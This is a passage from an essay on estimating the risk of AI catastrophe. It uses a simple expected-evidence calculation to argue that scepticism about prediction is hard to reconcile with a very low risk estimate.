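If Cowen is right about prediction, people should distrust precise dates, elaborate scenarios and claims that doom is nearly certain, but they should distrust reassuring forecasts just as much. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) calls the record of predicting disruptive technology "Abysmal!" and tells readers to ask what evidence lies behind a 10% chance of doom. The same question applies to an estimate of one in ten thousand.

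It is therefore hard to combine Cowen's argument with a very low estimate of the risk. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. Being open-minded, she also thinks there is a one in ten chance that new evidence will justifiably persuade her by 2030 that the figure is 5%. Those two beliefs conflict. Her estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, so it must be at least

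0.1 × 5% = 0.5%

To keep her estimate at 0.1%, she has to be at least 98% sure that she will never see such evidence. People who think nobody can foresee the future of AI can't be that sure.

She could try to defend the low figure by saying that when nobody knows anything, it is sensible to rely on the record of past technologies, a reading of Cowen that Alexander also considered. But then the figure comes entirely from that record and her choice of what to compare AI with, not from Cowen's argument.
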